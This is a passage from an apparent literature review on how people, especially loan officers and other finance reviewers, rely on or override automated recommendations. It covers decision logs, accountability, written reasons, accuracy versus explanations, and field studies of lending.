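A log that the officer can search could be much more useful than a label, because it can show how the model has done with people like the baker. Suppose the model was right about 28 of the 40 self-employed applicants in the log, or 70%. Forty cases are not many, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. But if the model did much better with salaried applicants, it would still make sense to check self-employed ones more carefully.

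Nearly all the recommendations that the bank can mark as right or wrong will be approvals, so the log would provide little evidence about whether the model is right to refuse the baker. It could still reveal inconsistencies. If last month the model approved a florist with almost the same income, debts and repayment history, the officer has a reason to review the refusal, whether or not the florist repays.

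Most of the relevant experiments gave people a summary of past performance, such as the single score used by Yin and colleagues, instead of a log. Dietvorst and colleagues used something closer to a log. They showed people a model's forecasts one by one, and many became less willing to use the model even though it outperformed them. Reading a log could have the same effect on an officer who notices the model's mistakes without considering how many a person would have made.

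Officers also have to open the log, and they might not if it is in a separate system. Most of Warren and colleagues' participants read the evidence, but it was on the same screen as the AI's verdict. None of these experiments tested whether being able to search past decisions made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Having to answer for a decision

The evidence on accountability is better, though much of it comes from students. The best-known experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), used a simulated flying task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes this kind of task in a related study of 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong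 instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or map. They relied on the aid when they shouldn't have even though they underestimated its overall accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

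That study shows how much room there was for improvement, though it did not test accountability. In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) found that accountability also reduced errors among 52 students doing a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable.

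It's less clear that imposing accountability works on professionals. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and people who feel accountable may be more careful anyway. Perhaps many professionals already feel accountable, so telling them they are makes little difference. If so, a bank would gain less from logging experienced officers' choices than the student experiments suggest.

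Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots also tended to remember seeing information they had expected but that wasn't there. This is a problem for any record that depends on what reviewers say they did. An officer who writes up decisions at the end of the day could sincerely record having checked a bank statement that was never in the file.

Earlier experiments had an authority figure present, which may have made people more careful. Wilkins (2019) tried to avoid this in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources people shared and in the individual scores of both person and partner, but did not clearly differ in combined score or in how prepared people felt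 to justify their decisions.

This is probably the closest of these experiments to switching a log on or off. But it was small, tested 11 outcomes, and changed two things at once, since people who expected an interview also had no reason to think their choices would go unrecorded. Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, and notes that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. Their duration matters for a bank, where officers may work under the same log for years without anyone asking them about it.

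### Having to write down a reason

Some records require the reviewer to give a reason as well as a decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion. About half, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason each time.

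| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

This improvement is large, and more useful than what most explanations achieved. Students who wrote reasons rejected many more of the flawed suggestions, and the five-point rise in their rejections of sound ones could be chance. Deciding on each suggestion separately without giving reasons didn't seem to help. In that group, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept everything with one click and 16% of the students who wrote reasons.

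Many of the reasons were poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" and "stronger evidence", and some gave the same reason several times. Of those who rejected the suggestion based on a bad theory, only 14 said that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it only because it didn't fit their argument or topic, which would also have been true of some real theories. An auditor reading these rejections would see that every decision was correct, but many of the students hadn't noticed the factual error.

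It isn't clear why writing reasons helped. The answers were anonymous and ungraded, so nobody could question a student about them later. The experiment tested the effect of writing reasons, not of being accountable for them. Having to give reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were bad, but Tao and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions.

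The effort of writing down reasons could be enough to reduce over-reliance on a system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think harder, such as delaying the AI's suggestion or making people ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. A bank might therefore get some of the benefit of written reasons by slowing officers down, without storing anything.

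Half the suggestions in the student experiment were flawed. If a model were wrong in only five cases out of 100 and having reviewers write reasons changed acceptance rates by the same amount, they would catch about 1.2 more errors per 100 cases. Excluding students who accepted every suggestion, those who wrote reasons typically took 22 seconds longer per suggestion, or about 37 minutes over 100 cases. Preventing one bad loan could easily justify that much of an officer's time, though a useful reason for a lending decision would probably take longer than 22 seconds to write.

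### Defensive agreement

Accountability can make people more careful or just more cautious, depending partly on who will ask the questions. According to the psychologist Tetlock, people who learn beforehand that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know often examine evidence more carefully and criticise their own reasoning in advance. In Tetlock's 1983 experiment, as described by Wilkins, people who expected to justify themselves to someone who disagreed with them either thought in a more complex way or shifted their views. An officer who knows that the head of lending likes the model may find it easier to shift their view.

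Which decisions the form asks reviewers to justify could also matter. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had to give reasons whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. A bank might instead ask for reasons only when an officer overrides the model. Overriding would then take more work than accepting, which would give a busy officer another reason to agree. A rule meant to make officers more careful could therefore increase over-reliance. None of these experiments tested such a rule or involved loan officers or auditors, so it's hard to say how often defensive agreement would happen in a bank.

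Making people explain their judgements doesn't reliably improve their accuracy, even when they have no machine to agree with. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), people had to justify randomly chosen judgements, much as a bank might question an officer about a sample of files. This made them less confident in those judgements but no more accurate.

The kind of task may explain some of the difference. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared people who had to answer for how they made decisions with people who had to answer for the results. Answering for the process led to better judgements in relatively simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece of information separately, but not in more complex ones, where the meaning of one piece depended on another. The baker's case is partly complex in this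 sense if her low income matters mainly because her debts are high. Spotting a fake reference is more like the simple tasks, so written reasons may help less with a lending decision than the student experiment suggests.

### Logging bundled with other features

Field studies could show how recording by a real system affects professionals' choices, but only if researchers vary the recording separately. *Decision Support That Respects Human Judgment* (Rao, 2026) reports a study of technologists at one site who checked the quality of CT scans with and without an AI. The AI attached a confidence band and a short reason to each recommendation, which the technologists could accept or override with one click, and the system logged what they did. With the AI, they worked faster and made fewer errors, and their overrides varied with its confidence.

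Logging may have contributed nothing to these results. The technologists could have made fewer errors because the AI gave good advice, and their overrides could have followed the confidence bands because the bands were on the screen. To isolate the effect of logging, the study would have needed a condition with the same AI, confidence bands and reasons but no log. Rao interprets the overrides as calibrated trust, but that also depends on whether the AI was wrong more often when its confidence was low. If it wasn't, the technologists were responding to the bands without getting better at finding its mistakes.

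## Which shapes trust most when accuracy, errors, explanations and records are compared?

In experiments that vary both accuracy and explanations, accuracy usually has a larger effect on how much people say they trust a system. This is partly because the experiments compare very good systems with terrible ones. Explanations can still have a larger effect on what people do with the system's recommendations. Researchers have hardly ever included audit records in these comparisons.

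Most experiments vary one factor and hold the rest fixed, so they can't show which affects trust most. They can't help a bank that wants its loan officers to rely on a scoring model more sensibly choose whether to pay for a more accurate model, clearer explanations or a searchable log. Lane and colleagues' study of the venture competition, for example, compared recommendations with and without reasons but used only one AI. Studies by Yin and colleagues and by Rechkemmer and Yin did compare stated with observed accuracy, and observed accuracy generally had the larger effect.

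### Accuracy against explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested every combination of three levels of accuracy and three kinds of explanation. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. For each tweet, it gave no explanation, highlighted the four words that had most influenced its answer, or highlighted four words picked at random. The analysis covers 286 people, about 32 for each of the nine combinations.

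The last two columns of the table show how often people switched to the classifier's answer when it differed from their own, first for cases where the classifier was right and then for cases where it was wrong.

| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust (1–5) | Switched to right answer | Switched to wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
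| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. People reported more trust in every version of a more accurate classifier than in any version of a less accurate one. Explanations never raised trust, and those showing random words lowered it for the 76% accurate classifier. Even explanations showing influential words lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier, perhaps because the words that influence a statistical model can look odd to a person.

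The ranking changes if we look at how often people followed wrong answers. Without explanations, they switched to wrong answers at similar rates regardless of the classifier's accuracy. But with the 97% classifier, highlighting the influential words raised the rate from 6% to 36%. The people who reported the most trust were therefore the least likely to switch to a wrong answer. The increase with highlighting is statistically significant, but the 97% classifier gave each person only about one chance to follow a wrong answer, so the two figures represent roughly two and eleven people. Papenmeier and colleagues consider their behavioural results ambiguous and say the measure needs validation.

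Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a rough measure of discernment. The difference was 20 to 24 points at every level of accuracy without explanations, and between −4 and 18 points with highlighted words. By this measure, explanations reduced discernment and accuracy made little difference, though the groups were small and these differences could be due to chance.

In the job-application experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, accuracy mattered more for behaviour too. The paper's test statistics imply that accuracy accounted for about 53% of the relevant variation in how far people's ratings were from the algorithm's, compared with 3% for explanations. The paper prints 3% for both, which looks like a mistake. The two percentages aren't really comparable, because the accuracy test compared each person's responses to accurate and inaccurate ratings, while the explanation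 test compared different people, whose ratings varied for many other reasons.

### What people say they want

Most other comparisons ask people about systems they will never use. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) varied seven features of hypothetical decisions about prison sentences and meal plans, and collected 640 ratings from 320 Mechanical Turk workers. Trustworthiness ratings rose from 2.0 to 2.4 on a four-point scale when workers were told that information about the model's training and testing would be available. They rose from 2.1 to 2.4 when workers were told that people could understand how the model reached its decisions.

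The testing information would include the model's accuracy, but participants never learned what that accuracy was, so the study tested openness about accuracy rather than accuracy itself. One of the four trustworthiness questions asked whether the decision maker needed more information about training and testing, which nearly guaranteed some effect on the trustworthiness ratings. But the effect was about as large on ratings of technical competence, which didn't include that question, so the question alone doesn't explain it.

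*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In representative samples from the US and UK, people rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5 on average across a range of uses. They cared about it more when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade it against accuracy, they put accuracy first under the same conditions. A bank loan can be both high-stakes and scarce, so someone like the baker might insist that a lender's model be understandable and still prefer a more accurate one that isn't.

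Choice experiments can estimate how much accuracy people would give up for transparency. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, more than 3,000 Germans repeatedly chose one of two algorithms with different features, or neither. The algorithms predicted burglaries for some participants and skin cancer for others. When the algorithms caught 5% to 15% of true cases, people valued transparency about as much as catching another 4% of cases. When the algorithms caught 85% to 95%, people valued it as much as catching just over another 6%.

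*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for an organisation to use. The systems were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent at all. The choices split about evenly, so roughly two thirds of people gave up at least ten points of accuracy for transparency. That is much more than the Germans in the other study would give up. However, the two studies measured performance differently, and people choosing for an organisation may want to understand the system they choose.

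People's choices also depended on what the system was for. Among people who saw error rates and didn't expect to justify their choice, the study's statistical model implies that about 41% would choose the most accurate system for medicine and 27% for credit scoring. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may not expect to understand medical decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* similarly found that members of citizens' juries valued explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere when weighing them against accuracy.

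*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) found that the public cared little about several features that often worry scholars. According to the German study, a 2022 paper by the same researchers found that people were influenced by the developer's reputation and the size of the dataset behind an algorithm, and that they wanted a human involved.

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 US adults to judge proposals for government algorithms that varied in nine ways. Accuracy mattered most for whether people thought a proposal was efficient, while policy area mattered most for whether they found it fair or acceptable. Explanations, advance notice, the chance of a hearing and human involvement also made proposals more acceptable.

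The table compares the studies that varied at least two of accuracy, explanations or transparency, and records.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Main result | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues, tweets | Accuracy; explanation | Reported trust, reliance | Accuracy mattered more for trust; explanations mattered more for following wrong answers | 286 adults online |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants | Accuracy; explanation | Reported trust, reliance | Accuracy mattered more for both | 218 adults, about 40% with recruiting experience |
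| Ashoori and Weisz | Testing information, interpretability, access to other decisions and four more features | Reported trust | Testing information and interpretability mattered more than access to other decisions | 320 online workers |
| Nussberger and colleagues | Accuracy; interpretability | Stated preference | Accuracy came first in direct trade-offs | 2,475 non-experts |
| *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* | Share of cases caught; transparency; stakeholder involvement; cost | Stated preference | Transparency was worth about 4 to 6 points | Over 3,000 German adults |
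| Hunsicker and colleagues, system choice | Accuracy against transparency; wording; use | Stated preference, reported trust | Choices split about evenly; accuracy was more popular for medicine | 468 adults online |
| Haim and Yogev | Nine features, including accuracy and explanations | Stated views | Accuracy mattered most for perceived efficiency | 1,213 US adults |

### Different outcomes give different rankings

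These studies measured different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. People asked to judge a system's efficiency will probably think about its errors, while people asked to judge its acceptability may think about whether they could challenge a decision. A loan officer deciding whether to follow a recommendation has to judge whether that particular recommendation is right. Even if accuracy mattered most for perceived efficiency and explanations for perceived acceptability, a bank couldn't learn from either result how to help the officer decide.

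The answer also depends on what people are judging. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied five characteristics, including reliability, and found that transparency and benevolence mattered most for trust in the companies that make AI. They did not measure trust in the systems. A bank might reasonably prefer a vendor that is open about its model's faults without wanting its officers to accept more of the model's recommendations.

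Wording alone can also change reported trust. In the study of system choice, some people read that a system was "95% accurate" and others that it made errors in 5% of cases. Those who read accuracy rates reported more trust in the system they chose, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, but the wording didn't clearly affect which system people chose.

Professionals' stated trust in algorithms may differ from how much they rely on them. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in these fields. They were sceptical of algorithms, but when predicting whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. The study didn't compare accuracy with explanations, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't use a survey of its officers'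 trust to decide whether accuracy or explanations would change their decisions.

### Bigger contrasts produce bigger effects

How much a factor seems to matter also depends on how widely researchers vary it. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, average reported trust was 0.83 points higher for the 97%-accurate classifier than for the 3%-accurate one. The largest average difference between explanation conditions was 0.23 points, between highlighting no words and highlighting random ones, so accuracy seems to matter more than three times as much when it varies this widely.

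No bank would knowingly give its officers a model that is wrong 97% of the time, so the comparison between the 97% and 76% accurate classifiers is more relevant. Trust in those two differed by 0.33 points, only about 1.4 times the effect of explanations. If trust changed steadily over that range, two extra points of accuracy would add only about 0.03. A bank choosing between a 90% and a 92% accurate model might therefore find that explanations affect its officers' trust more than the choice of model does, though in this experiment explanations lowered trust.

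The size of individual errors also matters. Before their job-application experiment, Hunsicker and colleagues tested ratings that were 20%, 30% or 40% too low on 16 people, and chose 40% so that the errors would be noticeable. That made sense for studying responses to visible errors, but smaller errors would probably have made accuracy look less important.

A feature's apparent importance depends on the range of values tested, and measuring every feature in the same units reduces this problem. In the German study's first experiment, participants valued knowing that the organisation using an algorithm understood how it worked about as much as a 4.5-percentage-point increase in the share of burglaries predicted. The algorithms predicted between 5% and 15% of burglaries, a range of ten points, so performance looks more than twice as important as transparency. If the range had been 5% to 8%,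 transparency would have looked 1.5 times as important as performance, even with the same preferences and the same 4.5-point value.

A bank could use a trade-off like this to compare its options, but it would need to measure its own trade-off. Even within the German study, the trade-off was larger for systems that already caught most cases. These trade-offs also reflect what the public wants from an algorithm, and an officer's decisions might not follow the same pattern.

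### The missing comparisons with records

The closest thing to an audit record in these studies is what Ashoori and Weisz call social transparency, the availability of information about the model's decisions for other people. It raised trustworthiness from 2.2 to 2.3 and accounted for about 1% of the variation, compared with 10% for information about training and testing and 7% for interpretability. One participant pointed out that a judge who couldn't see the model's other recommendations couldn't tell whether the current one was consistent with them.

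But the participants saw none of those other decisions, so the result shows how much people value the promise of a record. This is closer to the effect of a label than of reading a log.

The German study offered people two kinds of transparency. In one, the organisation using the algorithm understood how it worked, and in the other, independent experts tested it thoroughly. People valued these about equally in the first experiment. This is some evidence that outside audits don't earn extra public trust, but participants didn't see what the experts had found. In the robo-adviser experiment by Tausch and colleagues, which varied both quality checks and past results, the results affected trust much more than the checks did.

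Records might also work by making people answerable for their decisions. In the study of system choice, people who expected to justify their choice were somewhat more likely to pick an accurate system over a transparent one. Hunsicker and colleagues didn't draw conclusions from this effect because it was no longer statistically significant once they left out people who had misremembered whether they would be accountable.

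No published experiment seems to have varied both users' access to records of a system's individual decisions and at least one of the other factors (its stated accuracy, its errors or its explanations). Varying records and errors together would be especially useful, because a log's effect on trust should depend on the errors it contains. Suppose that reading the log raises officers' trust in a good model by 0.4 points and lowers their trust in a bad one by 0.4 points. The average effect would be zero, so a study that ranked factors by average effect would put the log last, even though it had moved trust in the right direction for both models, as the bank wanted.

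## How do reviewers in lending, investment and auditing treat automated recommendations?

People who work in finance don't generally follow automated recommendations blindly. In one large experiment, bankers and personnel staff nearly ignored AI systems that would have earned them more money. Loan officers at a Chinese lender also changed their model's recommendations, but on average their changes seem to have made the company money. One likely reason for the difference is that the loan officers had information about borrowers that the model lacked, whereas the people in the experiment had the same facts as the AI.

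### Professionals who barely followed either AI

In an experiment with 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also received a loan of 100 points, which the experimenters tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants. Bankers chose one of each pair to lend to, and personnel staff chose one to hire. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done, and averaged €4.40 for bankers and €6.00 for personnel staff.

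Everyone saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the second AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each AI graded applicants overall and on each characteristic it used, so only the second graded gender and nationality.

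The table shows the average result for the applicants whom professionals chose and for those the AI recommended. The result is the number of points repaid on a loan of 100 for bankers, and the number of correct sums for personnel staff.

| | Professionals' choices | AI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Bankers, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
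| Personnel staff, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Personnel staff, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Personnel staff, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and got 61 sums right, so the professionals did about as well as random choice would have. Having an AI didn't help, because they hardly used it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AIs were trained on these same 528 applicants and would probably do less well with new ones, but in this experiment most people would have earned more by following the AIs.

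The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either much. A conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. EU Policy Lab's news article about the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people were "just as likely" to follow either kind of AI but leaves out how little they followed them, so a reader could wrongly conclude that professionals accept whatever an AI recommends.

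"Algorithm aversion" may also be too strong a term. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to use a model after watching it make mistakes, but these professionals received no feedback about the AI's performance and rated its accuracy and fairness fairly positively. The conference paper's account of the instructions includes no accuracy figure, so the professionals may have had no reason to think the AI's judgement was better than their own. Their self-reported reliance on the AI had no detectable relation to how often they followed it, which is another reason not to measure reliance with questionnaires.

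### Overriding to suit one's own preferences

An AI with a weak influence on decisions can still cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose bankers choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and without AI they choose the woman 500 times. If an AI always recommends the man and changes 5% of their choices, they choose the woman 450 times. In the experiment, professionals without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men and Germans.

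The professionals had also said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and these stated preferences predicted their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they liked, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

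The evidence for selective following is mixed. Preferences for women or Italians affected choices about equally whether people had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI, so people may simply have chosen whom they would have chosen anyway. The evidence is better for gender, because the discriminatory AI shifted male professionals' choices towards male applicants more than it shifted female professionals' choices. The longer report is inconsistent about whether the AI influenced Germans or Italians more.

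A bank can't assume that a fair model will produce fair decisions. If reviewers follow the model only slightly more often than chance, most decisions will reflect the reviewers' own biases.

### What the professionals asked for

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants, seven of whom also joined group discussions. The 13 had volunteered, so they may not represent the other 1,398, but their comments suggest why they made so little use of the AI.

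The finance staff wanted to know how decisions had turned out. One asked for a "back test" comparing the AI's earlier recommendations with what later happened. Others said good results would make them rely on the AI more. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. One banker described a similar existing rule that lets staff depart from a system's risk assessment if they have a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer.

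Such guidance would probably strongly influence staff, because participants generally put their employer's instructions ahead of their own views of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. A rule that let staff override recommendations only for business reasons might therefore discourage them from challenging one that was profitable but discriminatory.

Many participants also thought they were better than an AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics combined. For instance, a low income may matter less for someone young and well educated. But the models in the experiment could take such combinations into account. The researchers think their own explanations encouraged the mistake, because they used LIME, which explains a decision with a simple formula that gives each factor its own weight.

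### Learning from repeated credit ratings

Feedback of the kind the finance staff wanted seems to bring people's estimates closer to an AI's. Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary, describes six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness. They made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. They repeated this over 30 rounds and three sessions, with feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's.

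Over the three sessions, people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied more on its advice, and their accuracy improved. But their final answers still leaned towards their first estimates. People who shifted their answers further towards the AI's made smaller errors, so most would probably have done better by shifting further.

The researchers interpret this as people learning to trust the AI, but people could also have been getting better at rating companies. If the AI is usually close to the right answer, anyone who improves will make first estimates closer to the AI's, even if their trust in it doesn't change. The increase in reliance on the AI's advice is better evidence of trust. The summary gives no figures for any of these effects, so it's hard to judge whether they would matter to a bank.

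In some rounds, people also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its recommendation was close to this score, and relied on their own judgement when the two conflicted. Similarly, people in the used-car experiment followed an AI more when two of its verdicts agreed. Agreement with last year's score could be misleading, though, because a company that has just lost its largest customer may still have an excellent score from the year before.

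Loan officers would get such feedback much later, and almost none about the applicants they refuse.

### When overriding pays

Ideally, guidance on overriding would draw on evidence about which overrides worked. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Human experts made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023, the company brought in loan officers to review the AI's recommendations. It wanted to reach customers for whom personal knowledge might matter more, and to respond to a government cap on interest rates. The AI recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. Officers can change any of these, including by approving a loan the AI would refuse.

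Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers approved 27% more money than the AI recommended, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. The officers' decisions earned more than the AI's would have on 57% of the loans.

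This comparison depends heavily on the estimate, which assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's very different terms. A higher interest rate might have caused more defaults, while a smaller loan might have been easier to repay. If the AI recommended refusal, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate. Some of the extra profit may have come from lending more, not from judging borrowers better. The data include only approved loans, so they can't show whether officers were right to refuse applicants whom the AI would have accepted.

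The comparisons between kinds of loan may be more informative. On average, officers' changes were worth 0.21% of the loan. The table shows how much more or less they were worth in certain circumstances, also as a percentage of the loan.

| Circumstance | Difference in value |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer commented on a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
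| Officer noted the business's prospects | +0.22 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower had a hometown tie | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already used | −0.48 |
| Decision came near a national holiday | −0.39 |
| Decision came at one of the busiest hours | −0.23 |

Officers seem to have added the most value when they knew something that a model would struggle to use. One officer, for example, wrote that a food processor's son was willing to help pay the interest. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the professionals and the AI had the same few facts about each applicant, so the professionals could outperform the AI only by interpreting those facts better.

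Personal knowledge can also mislead. A loan officer who knows that the baker has just won a contract to supply a hotel has a good reason to question a refusal. But an officer may also want to approve the loan because they grew up in the same town, and could honestly mistake that connection for evidence that the baker is more likely to repay.

Chen and colleagues blame algorithm aversion for the poor results for borrowers with other loans and for officers who asked for information the AI already had. They illustrate this with the remark that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But the data don't show what the officers were thinking. An officer might ask for a bank statement again because a figure looks wrong, and borrowers with several loans may simply be hard for people to assess. The statistical models that include these factors explain only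 about 1% to 2% of the variation in results, so they would be a poor guide to whether any single override was wise.

In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on their default rates as well as on how many loans they approved. Before the change, decisions involving a hometown tie had been worth 1.57% of the loan less than others. Afterwards the difference was 0.31%, which could be due to chance. Notes about family support also became more valuable. But decisions made at the busiest hours, which had shown no measurable difference before, were now worth 0.60% of the loan less than others. Decisions by officers who were behind their colleagues also got worse. Perhaps officers took more care over each file and then tired or ran out of time. The company introduced the policy for everyone at once, so other changes that July may also have affected the results.

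In an earlier field experiment, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) also found that letting lenders adjust an AI model's credit recommendations could improve results.

### Choosing not to see the reasons

Incentives can also affect what reviewers want to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The participants came from Prolific, a paid-study website, where Chan had planned to recruit 2,500 people (*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, 2025). They considered two borrowers, one of whom an AI classed as a higher risk, and could approve both or only one. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's assessment.

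According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants were paid a flat bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, which aligned their interests with the lender's. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the risk scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

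The gap was largest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, so participants don't seem to have been avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that people who profit from a recommendation would rather not learn that it is discriminatory. Other participants seem to have disapproved. When they could pay to reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out.

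People were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat two borrowers equally when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised one borrower's predicted risk. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Most people therefore still favoured the borrower the AI had rated safer.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people don't always correct a bias they see. Participants judged an AI's predictions about whether borrowers would repay on time. Many who saw explanations said they tried to ignore gender, and some corrected the AI's predictions about women. But others agreed with the AI even after the researchers had told them it was biased. One accepted a favourable prediction about a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to complete their loans.

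Chan's second experiment suggests that people also avoid explanations because they underestimate how useful explanations could be. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of the borrower's two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

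Participants would pay 25.6% less for the explanation after receiving this information, although it should have made the explanation more valuable. The explanation could tell them whether the gap had caused the high-risk label, in which case the label was probably wrong, or whether something else had, in which case the certificate was no reason to dismiss the warning. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers took them through this reasoning.

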